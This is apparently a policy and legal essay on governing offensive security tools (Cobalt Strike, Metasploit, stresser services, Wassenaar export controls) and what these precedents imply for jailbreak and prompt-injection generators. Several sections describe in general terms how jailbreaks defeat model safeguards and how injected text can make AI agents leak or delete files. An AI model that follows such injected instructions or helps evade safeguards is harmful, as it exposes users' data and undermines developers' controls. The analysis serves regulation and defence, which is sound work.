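A licensed copy of Cobalt Strike needs an authorisation file to start and checks the file every day. If the licence expires, its server shuts down after 14 days. Fortra tightened this system in version 4.9, released on 19 September 2023 (release notes in Fortra's *Cobalt Strike*, 2023). Each new file unlocks only one version, so a thief can't use it to start older versions. But the program runs on the customer's own machine and contacts Fortra only for updates, so someone who removes the check can keep using it without Fortra noticing.

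In November 2022, Google released free detection rules that recognise Cobalt Strike's components and their versions, as Tech Newsday's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors’ use of Cobalt Strike* (2022) reported. Cracked copies usually can't update, so Google treats an outdated version as a warning sign, according to The Cyber Post. Legitimate testers sometimes use old versions too, and Fortra still issues licence files for those versions.

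A version's age is also no help if criminals get hold of a current one. In November 2024 Hunt found a small group of servers running version 4.10, which had come out that July. Some used web addresses that imitated well-known brands, including Microsoft. The servers could have been part of a criminal campaign or a realistic red-team exercise, and Hunt acknowledged that rare customer numbers can come from red teams.

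### The court order and the police operation

In 2021 criminals used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. Microsoft also estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years, though presumably fewer were infected.

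On 31 March 2023 a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Health-ISAC helps health organisations share information about threats. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that the action included copyright claims because criminals had altered and misused both companies' code. Although the companies didn't know exactly who the criminals were, they could notify internet providers and computer emergency response teams, which could take the servers offline and cut the criminals' connection to infected computers.

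Microsoft linked cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The figure counts attacks by ransomware families that were associated with or deployed through cracked copies, so it doesn't show that criminals used Cobalt Strike in every attack.

Police took similar action on a larger scale in the last week of June 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency led the operation after more than two and a half years of work with foreign police forces and security companies. The operation targeted 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. Police took down some of the servers and notified providers about others. By the end of the week, 593 of the 690 instances (86%) were offline.

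That is a high success rate for one week, but a criminal who loses a server can rent another. More than eight months later, The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* gave the same total of 593, so either the other 97 had stayed up or nobody had updated the count.

### How much did criminal use fall?

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* reports that the fall was in the number observed each day. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains.

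Two other companies have published figures that run through 2025. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) how often it found Beacon. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counted the servers that control Cobalt Strike and similar tools.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortra, quoted by ITPro | Unauthorised copies observed each day | 2023 to early 2025 | Down 80% |
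| Mandiant | Share of its investigations that found Beacon | 2021 to 2025 | From 28% to 2% |
| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike's share of the servers it linked to such tools | 2024 to 2025 | From about two-thirds to just over half |

Fortra's daily count could fall even if criminals set up as many copies as before. The number online on a given day is roughly the number set up each day multiplied by how many days each one lasts. If criminals set up ten copies a day and each lasts 70 days on average, about 700 will be online at once. If takedowns cut the average to 14 days, about 140 will be online, an 80% fall.

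Faster takedowns probably explain part of Fortra's result. Fortra told The Record that the average time between detecting a copy and taking it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The Record's article doesn't give the earlier average, so the size of the effect is unclear. Faster takedowns are still useful, because an attacker who loses a server may also lose contact with the computers it controls.

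Mandiant's figures are better evidence that attackers have moved away from Cobalt Strike, since they come from actual break-ins. Beacon appeared in 28% of investigations in 2021, 15% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. But more than half of that decline came before 2023, the year of the court order. Better detection may have made the tool less attractive, and Mandiant's mix of clients also changes from year to year.

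Recorded Future's figures show a much smaller decline, but they cover a different period and include servers that lawful testers may be running. The company also started tracking more tools in 2025, which by itself reduced Cobalt Strike's share, and it reported only a slight fall in the number of Cobalt Strike detections. A single network can also make such counts jump. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a brief rise in December 2025 that came from one organisation's newly allocated address blocks.

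Attackers still use Cobalt Strike. In its review of the first half of the year, Recorded Future (2026) listed Beacon, the tool's payload, among the malware most often associated with what attackers do after exploiting a flaw.

Some attackers have probably switched to other tools. Fortra's Bob Erdman told ITPro that criminals had changed their tactics, as the company had expected. He also expected some to move their servers to countries where police and Fortra would have more trouble reaching them. Between 2024 and 2025, RedGuard's share of the servers Recorded Future detected rose from about 2% to 5%, and Supershell's from less than 0.5% to more than 2%. Mandiant also reports that attackers use legitimate programs and features already present in a victim's systems, which are harder to detect. The crackdown may have made attacks slower or more expensive, but attacks did not necessarily fall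 as much as Beacon did.

### Metasploit and the argument over open release

The programmer H. D. Moore released Metasploit in 2003. It now contains more than 2,000 exploits, pieces of code that each use a particular software flaw to break into a computer. The user picks an exploit and combines it with a payload, the code that will run after the break-in. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and sells a commercial edition, but anyone can still download, alter and share the main program. Outside contributors submit new exploits, which Rapid7's staff and senior volunteers review.

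Supporters of this approach argue that defenders need working exploits. A software maker may play down a flaw, and an IT department with hundreds of patches to install has to decide which ones are urgent. Running the exploit shows whether the flaw is real and, later, whether the patch fixed it. Supporters add that serious attackers can write their own exploits, so secrecy mostly keeps exploits from students and small companies.

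Critics reply that writing a reliable exploit takes skill and time, and Metasploit spares attackers the need for both. A hospital may need weeks to patch every machine, but an attacker can download a new exploit in a minute and needs to find only one unpatched machine. They worry less about the most skilled attackers than about the far larger number who couldn't have written the exploit themselves.

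Recent figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws give some support to both sides. In 2018, the average exploited flaw came under attack 63 days after its patch. By 2025, Google's analysts estimated that attacks began about seven days before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Those early attackers weren't waiting for a public project to release an exploit after the patch. But more attackers often follow. At least four groups probably exploited one flaw in SAP's business software before its April 2025 patch, and Google's analysts tracked six more afterwards. These figures don't show how many of the later groups used published code, and researchers still disagree about how much publication adds to attacks.

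Comparing the two tools suggests that vetting affected criminals' choices less than one might expect. Metasploit came second in Recorded Future's 2025 ranking, with just over 10% of the servers, far behind Cobalt Strike. The gap partly reflects the tools' different uses, because an intruder who wants to stay in a network needs a server for longer than one who only wants to get in. Recorded Future also counted some of Metasploit's components separately. Still, criminals stole Cobalt Strike even though free alternatives were available, presumably because they found it better. Two other commercial tools in the top twenty, Brute Ratel C4 and Venom Software, have also leaked.

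One clear advantage of open release is that defenders can read the code and learn to recognise it. Recorded Future, for example, says that open-source remote-access malware is easy to obtain but can also be easier for security software to detect.

### What carries over to attack generators

Fortra can mark its copies because Cobalt Strike leaves files on victims' computers. A jailbreak is only text, so a customer can copy it without including anything that identifies the generator. A seller could make its software attach a customer number to every message it sends, so that model developers could recognise authorised tests. Criminals would remove or fake the number, so it would be weak evidence about an attack, but it could help an honest bank explain a burst of suspicious messages before the developer closed its account.

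Hosting an attack generator protects it much better than a licence file does. Customers never receive the program, so they can't crack it, and the seller can close a stolen account as soon as it notices the theft. Fortra, by contrast, is still tracking down copies of versions it released years ago. Hosting doesn't protect the jailbreaks the generator produces, though, because they work without it, whereas a Beacon file needs a server to send it commands. Criminals can also buy access to other people's accounts, as Trim did.

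Defenders can write a signature for Beacon because parts of its code stay the same from one attack to the next, but its users can disguise its network traffic. About half of the Cobalt Strike servers with customised traffic in 2025 made that traffic look like jQuery, code that millions of ordinary websites use. Jailbreaks are harder to match because an attack generator can reword a prompt hundreds of times without changing its goal. Filters that judge the meaning of a message can catch many of the variations, but they also block some innocent requests. Signatures work best against services like Kriminal that send the same text every time.

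Jailbreaks are also often harder to fix completely than software flaws. A software maker can usually rewrite the faulty code behind an exploit so that the exploit stops working on every patched computer. A model developer can train a model to resist a jailbreak, but similar ones may still work some of the time, especially if the attacker keeps trying. Supporters of Metasploit can argue that publishing an exploit speeds up a complete repair, but that argument is weaker for jailbreaks because publication may lead to only a partial repair.

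Model developers have an advantage in delivering repairs. Anthropic can change a filter on its own servers and protect all its customers the same day, without waiting for thousands of IT departments to install a patch. Nobody can do this for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Ownership is simpler in most penetration tests because the client usually controls the systems being tested. Large cloud companies publish standing permission for customers to test the servers they rent, within limits such as a ban on knocking services offline. Model developers could do the same for attacks on a customer's chatbot, perhaps with limits on the number of attempts and on the most dangerous subjects. Banks and sellers would then not need to ask permission before every routine test.

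The crackdown on Cobalt Strike would be hard to repeat against downloaded attack generators. Cobalt Strike's Beacon has to contact a server, and researchers can often find these servers by scanning the internet. Promptfoo or PyRIT can run on a laptop and send messages to a chatbot as an ordinary customer would, leaving no criminal server to find. Usually only the chatbot's owner and the model's developer can see the attack, so they would have to detect it.

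Copyright wouldn't help much in controlling jailbreak tools. Microsoft and Fortra could complain that criminals had altered and misused their code, but the licences for Promptfoo, PyRIT and Metasploit allow anyone to copy and alter them. Gray Swan could make such a claim if someone stole Shade. A court could order the websites and servers of hosted services like Kriminal offline, but if the operators had written their own code, the company suing would need a legal argument other than copyright.

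## Stresser services: when "testing" is a cover for attack

Criminal law may provide such an argument, and prosecutors have already used it against people who sold attacks and called them tests. Stressers, also known as booters, are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or internet connection with traffic until it stops responding. The name suggests load testing, a legitimate service that shows a company how much traffic its own website can handle. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical price at $10 to $20 a month. Customers open an account and enter an address to attack. Many are gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

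Much of the attack traffic comes from other people's servers. The stresser sends a server a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. The server's owner, who never agreed to take part, pays for most of the traffic.

### Why the terms of use failed

Stressers' terms of service usually allowed customers to attack only their own networks. John Dobbs, whom US prosecutors accuse of running IPStresser, said in 2015 that his terms protected him because customers had to sign them digitally, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Prosecutors charged him anyway in December 2022, alleging that the site had launched about 30 million attacks.

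The FBI's *Booter and Stresser Services Increase the Scale and Frequency* acknowledges that a stress test can be lawful if the target's owner permits it. Prosecutors therefore had to show that operators knew their customers lacked permission. When the FBI asked to seize dozens of stresser domains in 2022, Peterson, an FBI agent, set out the evidence in *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant*. Agents had opened accounts and attacked computers with the owners' consent, and none of the sites ever asked the agents to confirm that they had any right to the target.

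The advertising used words like "destroy" and "beg for mercy", which make little sense as a pitch to someone testing their own network. Many sites also offered tools for finding a victim's internet address, which an owner would already know. Peterson had read thousands of messages between operators and customers, including requests for help taking down a particular site. He concluded that the terms were "essentially a pretense". Even a customer who owned the target couldn't consent on behalf of the strangers whose servers carried the attack.

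An affidavit contains only one side's claims, but a jury convicted Matthew Gatrel on similar evidence in 2021. He ran a stresser called DownThem and a second business, AmpNode, that rented out servers for attacks. DownThem's records showed more than 2,000 users and 200,000 attacks. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Illinois Man Convicted of Federal Criminal Charges*, Gatrel advised customers on how to beat particular defences, and sometimes attacked a prospective customer's intended victim and sent a screenshot as proof. He had also told agents that at least half of AmpNode's customers were probably running their own attack services (Peterson, *Criminal Complaint*).

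Gatrel received two years in prison. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States of America v. Matthew Gatrel* (2023), a decision that doesn't set a precedent. The court pointed to his bragging, his explanations of the services' power and his customer support. It added that prosecutors didn't have to prove actual damage, because attempting and conspiring to cause it were enough.

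### How long did enforcement work?

Collier and colleagues used data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre to measure how the number of attacks changed after arrests, sentences and takedowns. The centre counts attacks using decoy servers that attackers mistake for ones they can exploit. The researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that stressers publish to attract customers.

They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 roughly as follows:

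log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + time of year + effect of the intervention

The FBI's operation in December 2018 had an estimated effect of −0.393, which means there were about 32% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

The table adds two later rounds of seizures, which Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied with similar models.

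| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its stresser section, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the stresser vDOS, December 2017 | Down 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other events, October 2018 | Down 40% | 8 weeks |
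| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant change | None |

The first five rows make enforcement look more reliable than it was. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in attacks and matched them to events, so the list leaves out events that weren't followed by a drop, such as the sentencing of Titaniumstresser's operator in April 2017. They concluded that court cases had no consistent effect. The Mirai result is large, but other events may have contributed to it, and attacks on Russia didn't fall significantly. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led it.

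Police advertising seemed to work for longer. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for stressers that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK had been rising throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the US rose faster than before. Growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Vu and colleagues put the campaign's cost at only a few thousand pounds. The evidence comes from one campaign in one country, but the comparison with the US makes it fairly persuasive.

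The seizures of December 2022 took down 48 stressers, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. The revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, yet attacks recovered within about six weeks, so customers had presumably gone elsewhere. All 11 stressers seized in May 2023 returned. The two largest stressers survived both rounds of seizures.

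Converted into percentages, the model's estimates of the fall in attacks in December 2022 range from 13% in the stressers' own figures to 43% in one network of decoy servers. Some of the fall may be seasonal, because two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there had been no comparable takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. They also say that attacks recovered from the 2018 operation in about six weeks, although the earlier study they cite found that the effect lasted ten weeks.

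Vu and colleagues list several police actions in 2024, including the seizure of 27 stressers that December, but their attack data end in June 2023. In April 2026, an operation involving 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to users and took down 53 domains, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. That September, the US seized NightmareStresser, after seizing a related domain in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

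Seizing the websites of hosted jailbreak services would probably also help only briefly, since a new domain costs little. Warning adverts might deter curious teenagers who think that jailbreaking for hire is harmless. They would have less effect on fraudsters, who already know that they are breaking the law.

### Three laws on supplying attack tools

Gatrel took part in his customers' attacks, but some laws also punish people for supplying the tools. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires member countries to make this a crime, though they can opt out of much of it. Britain's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, and Germany's is section 202c of its Criminal Code.

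| Law | Programs covered | What the seller must intend or believe | Treatment of dual-use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems | That someone will use the program for one of those offences | Excludes supply for authorised testing or protection |
| UK, section 3A | Any program or data | That someone will use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offence, or a belief that this is likely | No exemption in the Act, but guidance tells prosecutors to consider lawful uses |
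| Germany, section 202c | Those whose purpose is spying on or intercepting data, with related sections adding data tampering and sabotage | That the sale helps to prepare such an offence | A program's suitability for crime isn't enough |

The treaty's drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. They thought that covering only programs made exclusively for crime would make the offence too hard to prove, but they didn't want to criminalise ordinary security tools. According to their explanatory report, they expected the wording to exclude most dual-use programs.

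Section 3A is the broadest of the three because a seller can be guilty without wanting anyone to commit a crime. Its breadth depends on what "likely" means. The maker of a popular free tool can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it, even if any particular user probably won't. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and has many lawful users, which reduces the risk. Promptfoo would do well on that test, but a new tool from an unknown researcher might not, even if it worked the same way.

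German security professionals challenged section 202c soon after it took effect in 2007. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in 2009, holding that the law covers only programs whose makers had a criminal purpose. That purpose must be outwardly visible. The program's design can show it, as can advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. A tester who obtains malware for an authorised test isn't preparing a crime.

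The US opted out of Article 6 for tools meant mainly to interfere with data or systems, a category that would include stresser software. American prosecutors instead charge operators with conspiracy or with aiding their customers' attacks.

### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

All three laws depend on another offence, so if jailbreaking a chatbot isn't a computer crime, a program that only produces jailbreaks is hard to describe as a tool for committing one.

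There is a good argument that jailbreaking a chatbot isn't unauthorised access. The user has an account, types into the box provided and receives an answer written for them. Nobody else's data leaks and the model stays the same. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't exceeded his authorised access when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. A person who breaks a chatbot's terms of service could make the same argument.

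But a jailbreak also defeats a technical barrier, whereas the officer only broke a rule about how to use his access. A prosecutor could argue that the safeguards put some answers off limits to every user, much as a password does with a file. In *Van Buren*, the Court did not decide whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from contracts and policies.

British law gives prosecutors more grounds for a case. Access is unauthorised if the user lacks consent to access "of the kind in question", and a developer that bans jailbreaking can argue that it never consented to that kind. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had bombarded his former employer with emails. The High Court held that the owner of an email server consents to ordinary messages but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. British law also punishes unauthorised acts intended to impair a program, even temporarily,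 and a filter is a program. The defence would reply that the filter ran as built and gave a wrong result.

No published ruling seems to settle the question. The closest case may be a lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024 against a group that had bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's hosted image generator. Microsoft relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website the group used. But the group had also used stolen customer keys, which would make the access unauthorised regardless of what anyone typed.

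In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. It found that researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not the ban. The decision concerned only copyright law, so it doesn't show how a court would apply hacking law.

Prompt injection is much easier to prosecute. An attacker who gets an AI agent to send out its user's private files has obtained data without permission, and one who gets it to delete them has interfered with data. At the other extreme, a person who jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer hasn't accessed anyone else's system.

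The seller's liability can also depend on what a customer does with a jailbroken model. If the customer uses it to write malware and then breaks into a company's systems, a British prosecutor could argue that the seller supplied something that assisted the break-in, whether or not the jailbreak was itself a crime. Phishing for money is primarily fraud, which Article 6 doesn't cover, but Britain has a separate offence of supplying articles for use in fraud.

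### What would count against a seller

The stresser cases suggest that the lack of an ownership check would count for more with prosecutors alongside advertising aimed at criminals, such as Kriminal's. It wouldn't be enough on its own, because Gray Swan's public terms and Promptfoo's licence don't require one either.

Some features of a jailbreak tool would also be hard to explain as testing. One is a function that opens new accounts whenever a model developer closes the old ones, which a tester with the developer's permission would rarely need. It might be the closest equivalent to a stresser's address finder. Running the attacks on stolen keys would resemble the stressers' use of strangers' servers.

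Support messages could be the strongest evidence. Suppose a customer writes that a rival's chatbot keeps refusing and asks which attack to try next. A seller who answers with advice is doing something close to what Gatrel did. A seller who asks the customer for the rival's written permission, and closes the account if none arrives, would be hard to convict even under section 3A.

A seller might keep no messages or logs to avoid creating such evidence. Police could still buy the service and test it, as the FBI did with stressers. They would need a chatbot whose owner and model developer had both agreed to the attack. They could then pose as a customer with no connection to the chatbot and see whether the seller asked about permission or offered to help.

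## Wassenaar: export controls on intrusion software

Criminal law usually applies after a seller has helped someone attack a system. Export controls apply earlier, because a company may need a government licence to send a listed item abroad, even to an honest buyer. Since 2013 the main international control list, maintained under the Wassenaar Arrangement, has covered some tools for breaking into computers. The drafters were targeting spyware, so whether an attack generator needs a licence depends on whether their definition also covers software that writes prompts.

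The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. At the end of the Cold War, it replaced a committee that had kept Western arms and technology from the Soviet bloc (Ruohonen and Kimppa, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, 2019). Russia and Ukraine belong to it, but China and Israel don't. The members agree on a list, then each government decides which exports to license, and no member can veto another's decision. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) turns the agreed entries into law that binds every EU member state.

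The members last changed the list in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. Countries put changes into effect at different times, so an exporter has to check the current national text as well as the international one.

### What the entry controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines intrusion software by how it gets past defences and what it then does:

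intrusion software = (avoids monitoring tools or defeats protective countermeasures) and (takes or changes data, or diverts a program so that it runs outside instructions)

Intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to get past the defences of a computer or a network-capable device, such as a phone. A virus that hides from antivirus software and copies the victim's files meets the definition. Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copyright-protection software and programs for tracking a company's own equipment don't count.

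Intrusion software isn't itself controlled under this entry. The controls apply to the tools and knowledge behind it.

| Entry | What it controls | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | None of its own |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same purposes | Tools that only deliver updates the system's owner has authorised |
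| 4.D.1.a | Software for developing or producing the items above | None of its own |
| 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c | Specific information needed to develop, produce or use those items, or to develop intrusion software | Vulnerability disclosure and incident response |

If a company sells spyware to a foreign police force, the program installed on a suspect's phone is intrusion software, and this entry doesn't restrict its export. The company does need a licence to export the console that officers use to infect the phone and control the program. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the drafters wanted to separate exploits from surveillance software, which takes much more labour and supporting software to run. They also wanted to let malware researchers exchange samples without asking permission.

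### Surveillance sales to repressive governments

Human rights groups strongly influenced the 2013 decision. In the early 2010s, a series of cases drew attention to oppressive governments' use of surveillance technology. FinFisher was one product the drafters wanted to restrict. Just Security reported that its parent company marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how computers update their software.

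The case for export controls is strong when the customer is a secret police force. A dissident can't expect much help from the local courts, so the seller's own government may be the only one willing and able to stop the sale. Victims of a stresser, by contrast, can at least hope that their own police will investigate.

Supporters recognized that the controls had limits. Access Now, a digital rights group, thought they would cover systems that infect devices and are closely integrated with particular spyware platforms, but noted that they weren't designed to address every threat to privacy. Privacy International warned in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the wording had to be broad enough to cover a product and its variants without covering anything else. The controls also can't restrict a seller based in a country that doesn't apply them.

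### Why security researchers objected

Wassenaar's definition of intrusion software also described a lot of ordinary software. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples. Detours is a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's normal steps and changes them, and defenders use it to patch and monitor software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering how the operating system ran.

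Bratus and colleagues agreed that malware samples should stay free of controls, but thought this exemption did not match how researchers work, because researchers also need to share the tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically. The 2013 wording controlled those tools. Bratus and colleagues proposed instead to control software that secretly sends data out of a computer without the permission of its user or administrator, because surveillance depends on it. Their proposal would fit FinFisher well. It would also cover some prompt injections, if those counted as software, but not a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to write something forbidden.

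The EU put the 2013 changes into law relatively quickly, according to Lawfare, but the United States met opposition. On 20 May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that expressly covered "network penetration testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities". The rule also treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. A Google spokesperson called the proposal dangerously broad and vague, and security companies including FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed it, although other campaigners had pushed for the 2013 controls.

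BIS received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters argued that the entries covered more than the drafters intended and would require licences for legitimate work. Many also feared that controls on information about developing intrusion software could cripple research. The United States dropped the proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate.

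The members published three changes in December 2017. They replaced wording that covered any tool for operating or communicating with intrusion software with the narrower phrase "command and control". They excluded tools that only deliver authorised updates. They also exempted technology that people share to get a vulnerability fixed or respond to an incident. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, Grooten (2017) welcomed the exemptions because many of those who do this work are individuals or small companies with little capacity for export paperwork. Ruohonen and Kimppa were less satisfied because the treatment of vulnerabilities and exploits still depended on interpretation.

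### The American rule and its exception

BIS published a new rule on 21 October 2021. *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) reported that the department's stated purpose was to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices". The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS later made it final, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

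The rule includes a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception has several limits:

- It doesn't cover countries under the strictest US controls.
- It generally doesn't cover government customers from a longer list of countries, which includes China and Russia.
- Private customers in some of those countries can receive the intrusion tools only if they are US subsidiaries, banks, insurers or civilian health institutions, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
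- It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from its "owner, operator or administrator".

The last limit resembles the promise Superagent gets from its customers, but it puts the legal risk on the seller. The rule doesn't require sellers to ask for proof of permission, but a seller that ignored obvious warning signs could still lose the exception, because having reason to know is enough. It isn't clear whose permission would count for a bank's chatbot built on Claude, since the bank operates the chatbot but not the servers that run the model.

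BIS expected the exception to cover most exports under the new intrusion entries. It estimated that only 50 of about 1,060 shipments a year would need a licence application. But it had no data on these products, so it based the estimate on general figures for technology exports. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), however, described the exception as so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports.

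BIS also estimated that paperwork for the whole rule, which covers some internet surveillance equipment too, would take 84 hours a year and cost $2,520, based on 170 applications at about half an hour each. The estimate excludes the time exporters spend finding out whether they need a licence, which could be the larger burden for a small security company.

### Does an attack generator fit?

No published legal analysis seems to apply entry 4.D.4 to jailbreaks or prompt injections, so any answer has to rely on the entry's text, which a regulator could read differently. The entry covers an attack generator only if the attacks it produces are intrusion software, so the analysis has to start with the attacks.

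The first difficulty is whether a prompt is software. Wassenaar defines software as one or more programs in a tangible medium, and a program as instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into executable form. A jailbreak is usually ordinary prose. It probably isn't software, because the computer executes the model's code, and that code processes the jailbreak as data, much like a search query.

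A prompt injection aimed at an agent is harder to classify, because the agent may turn a sentence about deleting a file into a command that deletes it. But if that made the sentence a program, a request to sort a spreadsheet would be a program too. An injection that contained working code would be much easier to classify.

A model's safeguards also fit awkwardly under the definition's "protective countermeasures". Wassenaar describes these as "techniques designed to ensure the safe execution of code", such as sandboxing, which runs a program in an isolated space. Training a model to refuse changes what it writes, but the model's code runs just as safely whether it refuses or explains how to make a weapon. An attack designed to get an agent out of its sandbox would meet this part of the definition.

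Filters might instead count as monitoring tools. Wassenaar's examples of monitoring tools include firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, and a filter such as Gray Swan's Cygnal similarly checks messages for attacks. But a seller could argue that the definition covers tools that monitor "system behaviours or processes running on a device", not conversations. Whether an attack meets this part may therefore depend on which safeguards the target uses.

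The attack must also have one of the listed effects. As under hacking law, a jailbreak that only produces a forbidden answer is hard to describe as taking data, while a prompt injection that makes an agent leak or delete files clearly takes or changes data.

Some injections do neither, such as one that makes an agent recommend a particular product. For those, the question is whether the attack changes a program's "standard execution path". A traditional exploit can make a computer jump from a program's own code to code supplied by the attacker. During a prompt injection, the agent's software usually still reads a page, chooses an action and carries it out as normal, and the hidden text changes only which action it chooses.

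On that technical reading, the path stays the same. But the definition also mentions the path of a "process", and a regulator could argue that outside instructions had diverted the agent's task. Ruohonen and Kimppa noticed a similar problem with conventional software. Many flaws are errors of logic, which in their view makes it practically impossible to define "externally provided instructions".

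A generator that only jailbreaks chatbots probably falls outside Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software, because its output is neither software nor a means of taking or changing data. A generator built to steal data through prompt injection comes much closer to being covered, and the main question is whether the injected text counts as software.

Even if it does, the generator must be "specially designed or modified" for such attacks. A dedicated injection tool would probably qualify, but Abliteration's general-purpose model might not, because it will write a phishing email as readily as an injection.

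In the US, BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the rule doesn't control scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them and extracting data, or penetration-testing tools that aren't designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools. An attack generator that extracts data during a test couldn't rely on the exclusion for scanners.

BIS also discusses "jailbreaking" phones, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. A commercial tool specially designed to deliver the exploits used to do this could need a licence. This doesn't mean AI jailbreak tools need one too, because a phone jailbreak runs exploit code on the device, while an AI jailbreak usually only sends text to a model.

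Stretching the entry to cover attack generators might not achieve much anyway. Controlling spyware platforms makes sense because they are expensive and hard to replace, but Hagendorff and colleagues generated jailbreaks with only off-the-shelf models and written instructions. The entry would restrict the generator, which a capable buyer could rebuild, but a seller could still export a collection of working jailbreaks, because the entry doesn't control intrusion software itself.

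### Published, sold and hosted tools

Most free attack generators would be exempt even if regulators decided that they met the definition. Wassenaar doesn't control software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. Copyrighted software can still qualify, so the licences of Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak don't rule out the exemption. The attack-writing software that Promptfoo keeps on its own servers isn't published, but users of the free edition never receive a copy.

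The table applies BIS's 2022 guidance to different ways of supplying an attack generator, assuming that the entry covered it.

| What crosses the border | Likely treatment under the US rule |
|---|---|
| Published open-source code | Outside the rule |
| Closed software that a foreign customer downloads | Needs a licence unless an exception applies |
| Results of tests that the seller runs from a US server | Running the tests isn't an export |
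| Software on a tester's laptop during a trip abroad | Usually covered by a separate exception for tools of the trade |
| Jailbreaks that the generator has already produced | Not controlled as intrusion software |
| Unpublished instructions for developing new attacks | Controlled, unless shared to fix a vulnerability or respond to an incident |

A seller that explained a new attack to the model's developer could use the exemption for vulnerability disclosure, because the developer is responsible for fixing the model. The exemption wouldn't cover selling the same explanation to a foreign company that had no part in the fix. Researchers who intend to publish their work may qualify for a separate exemption for fundamental research.

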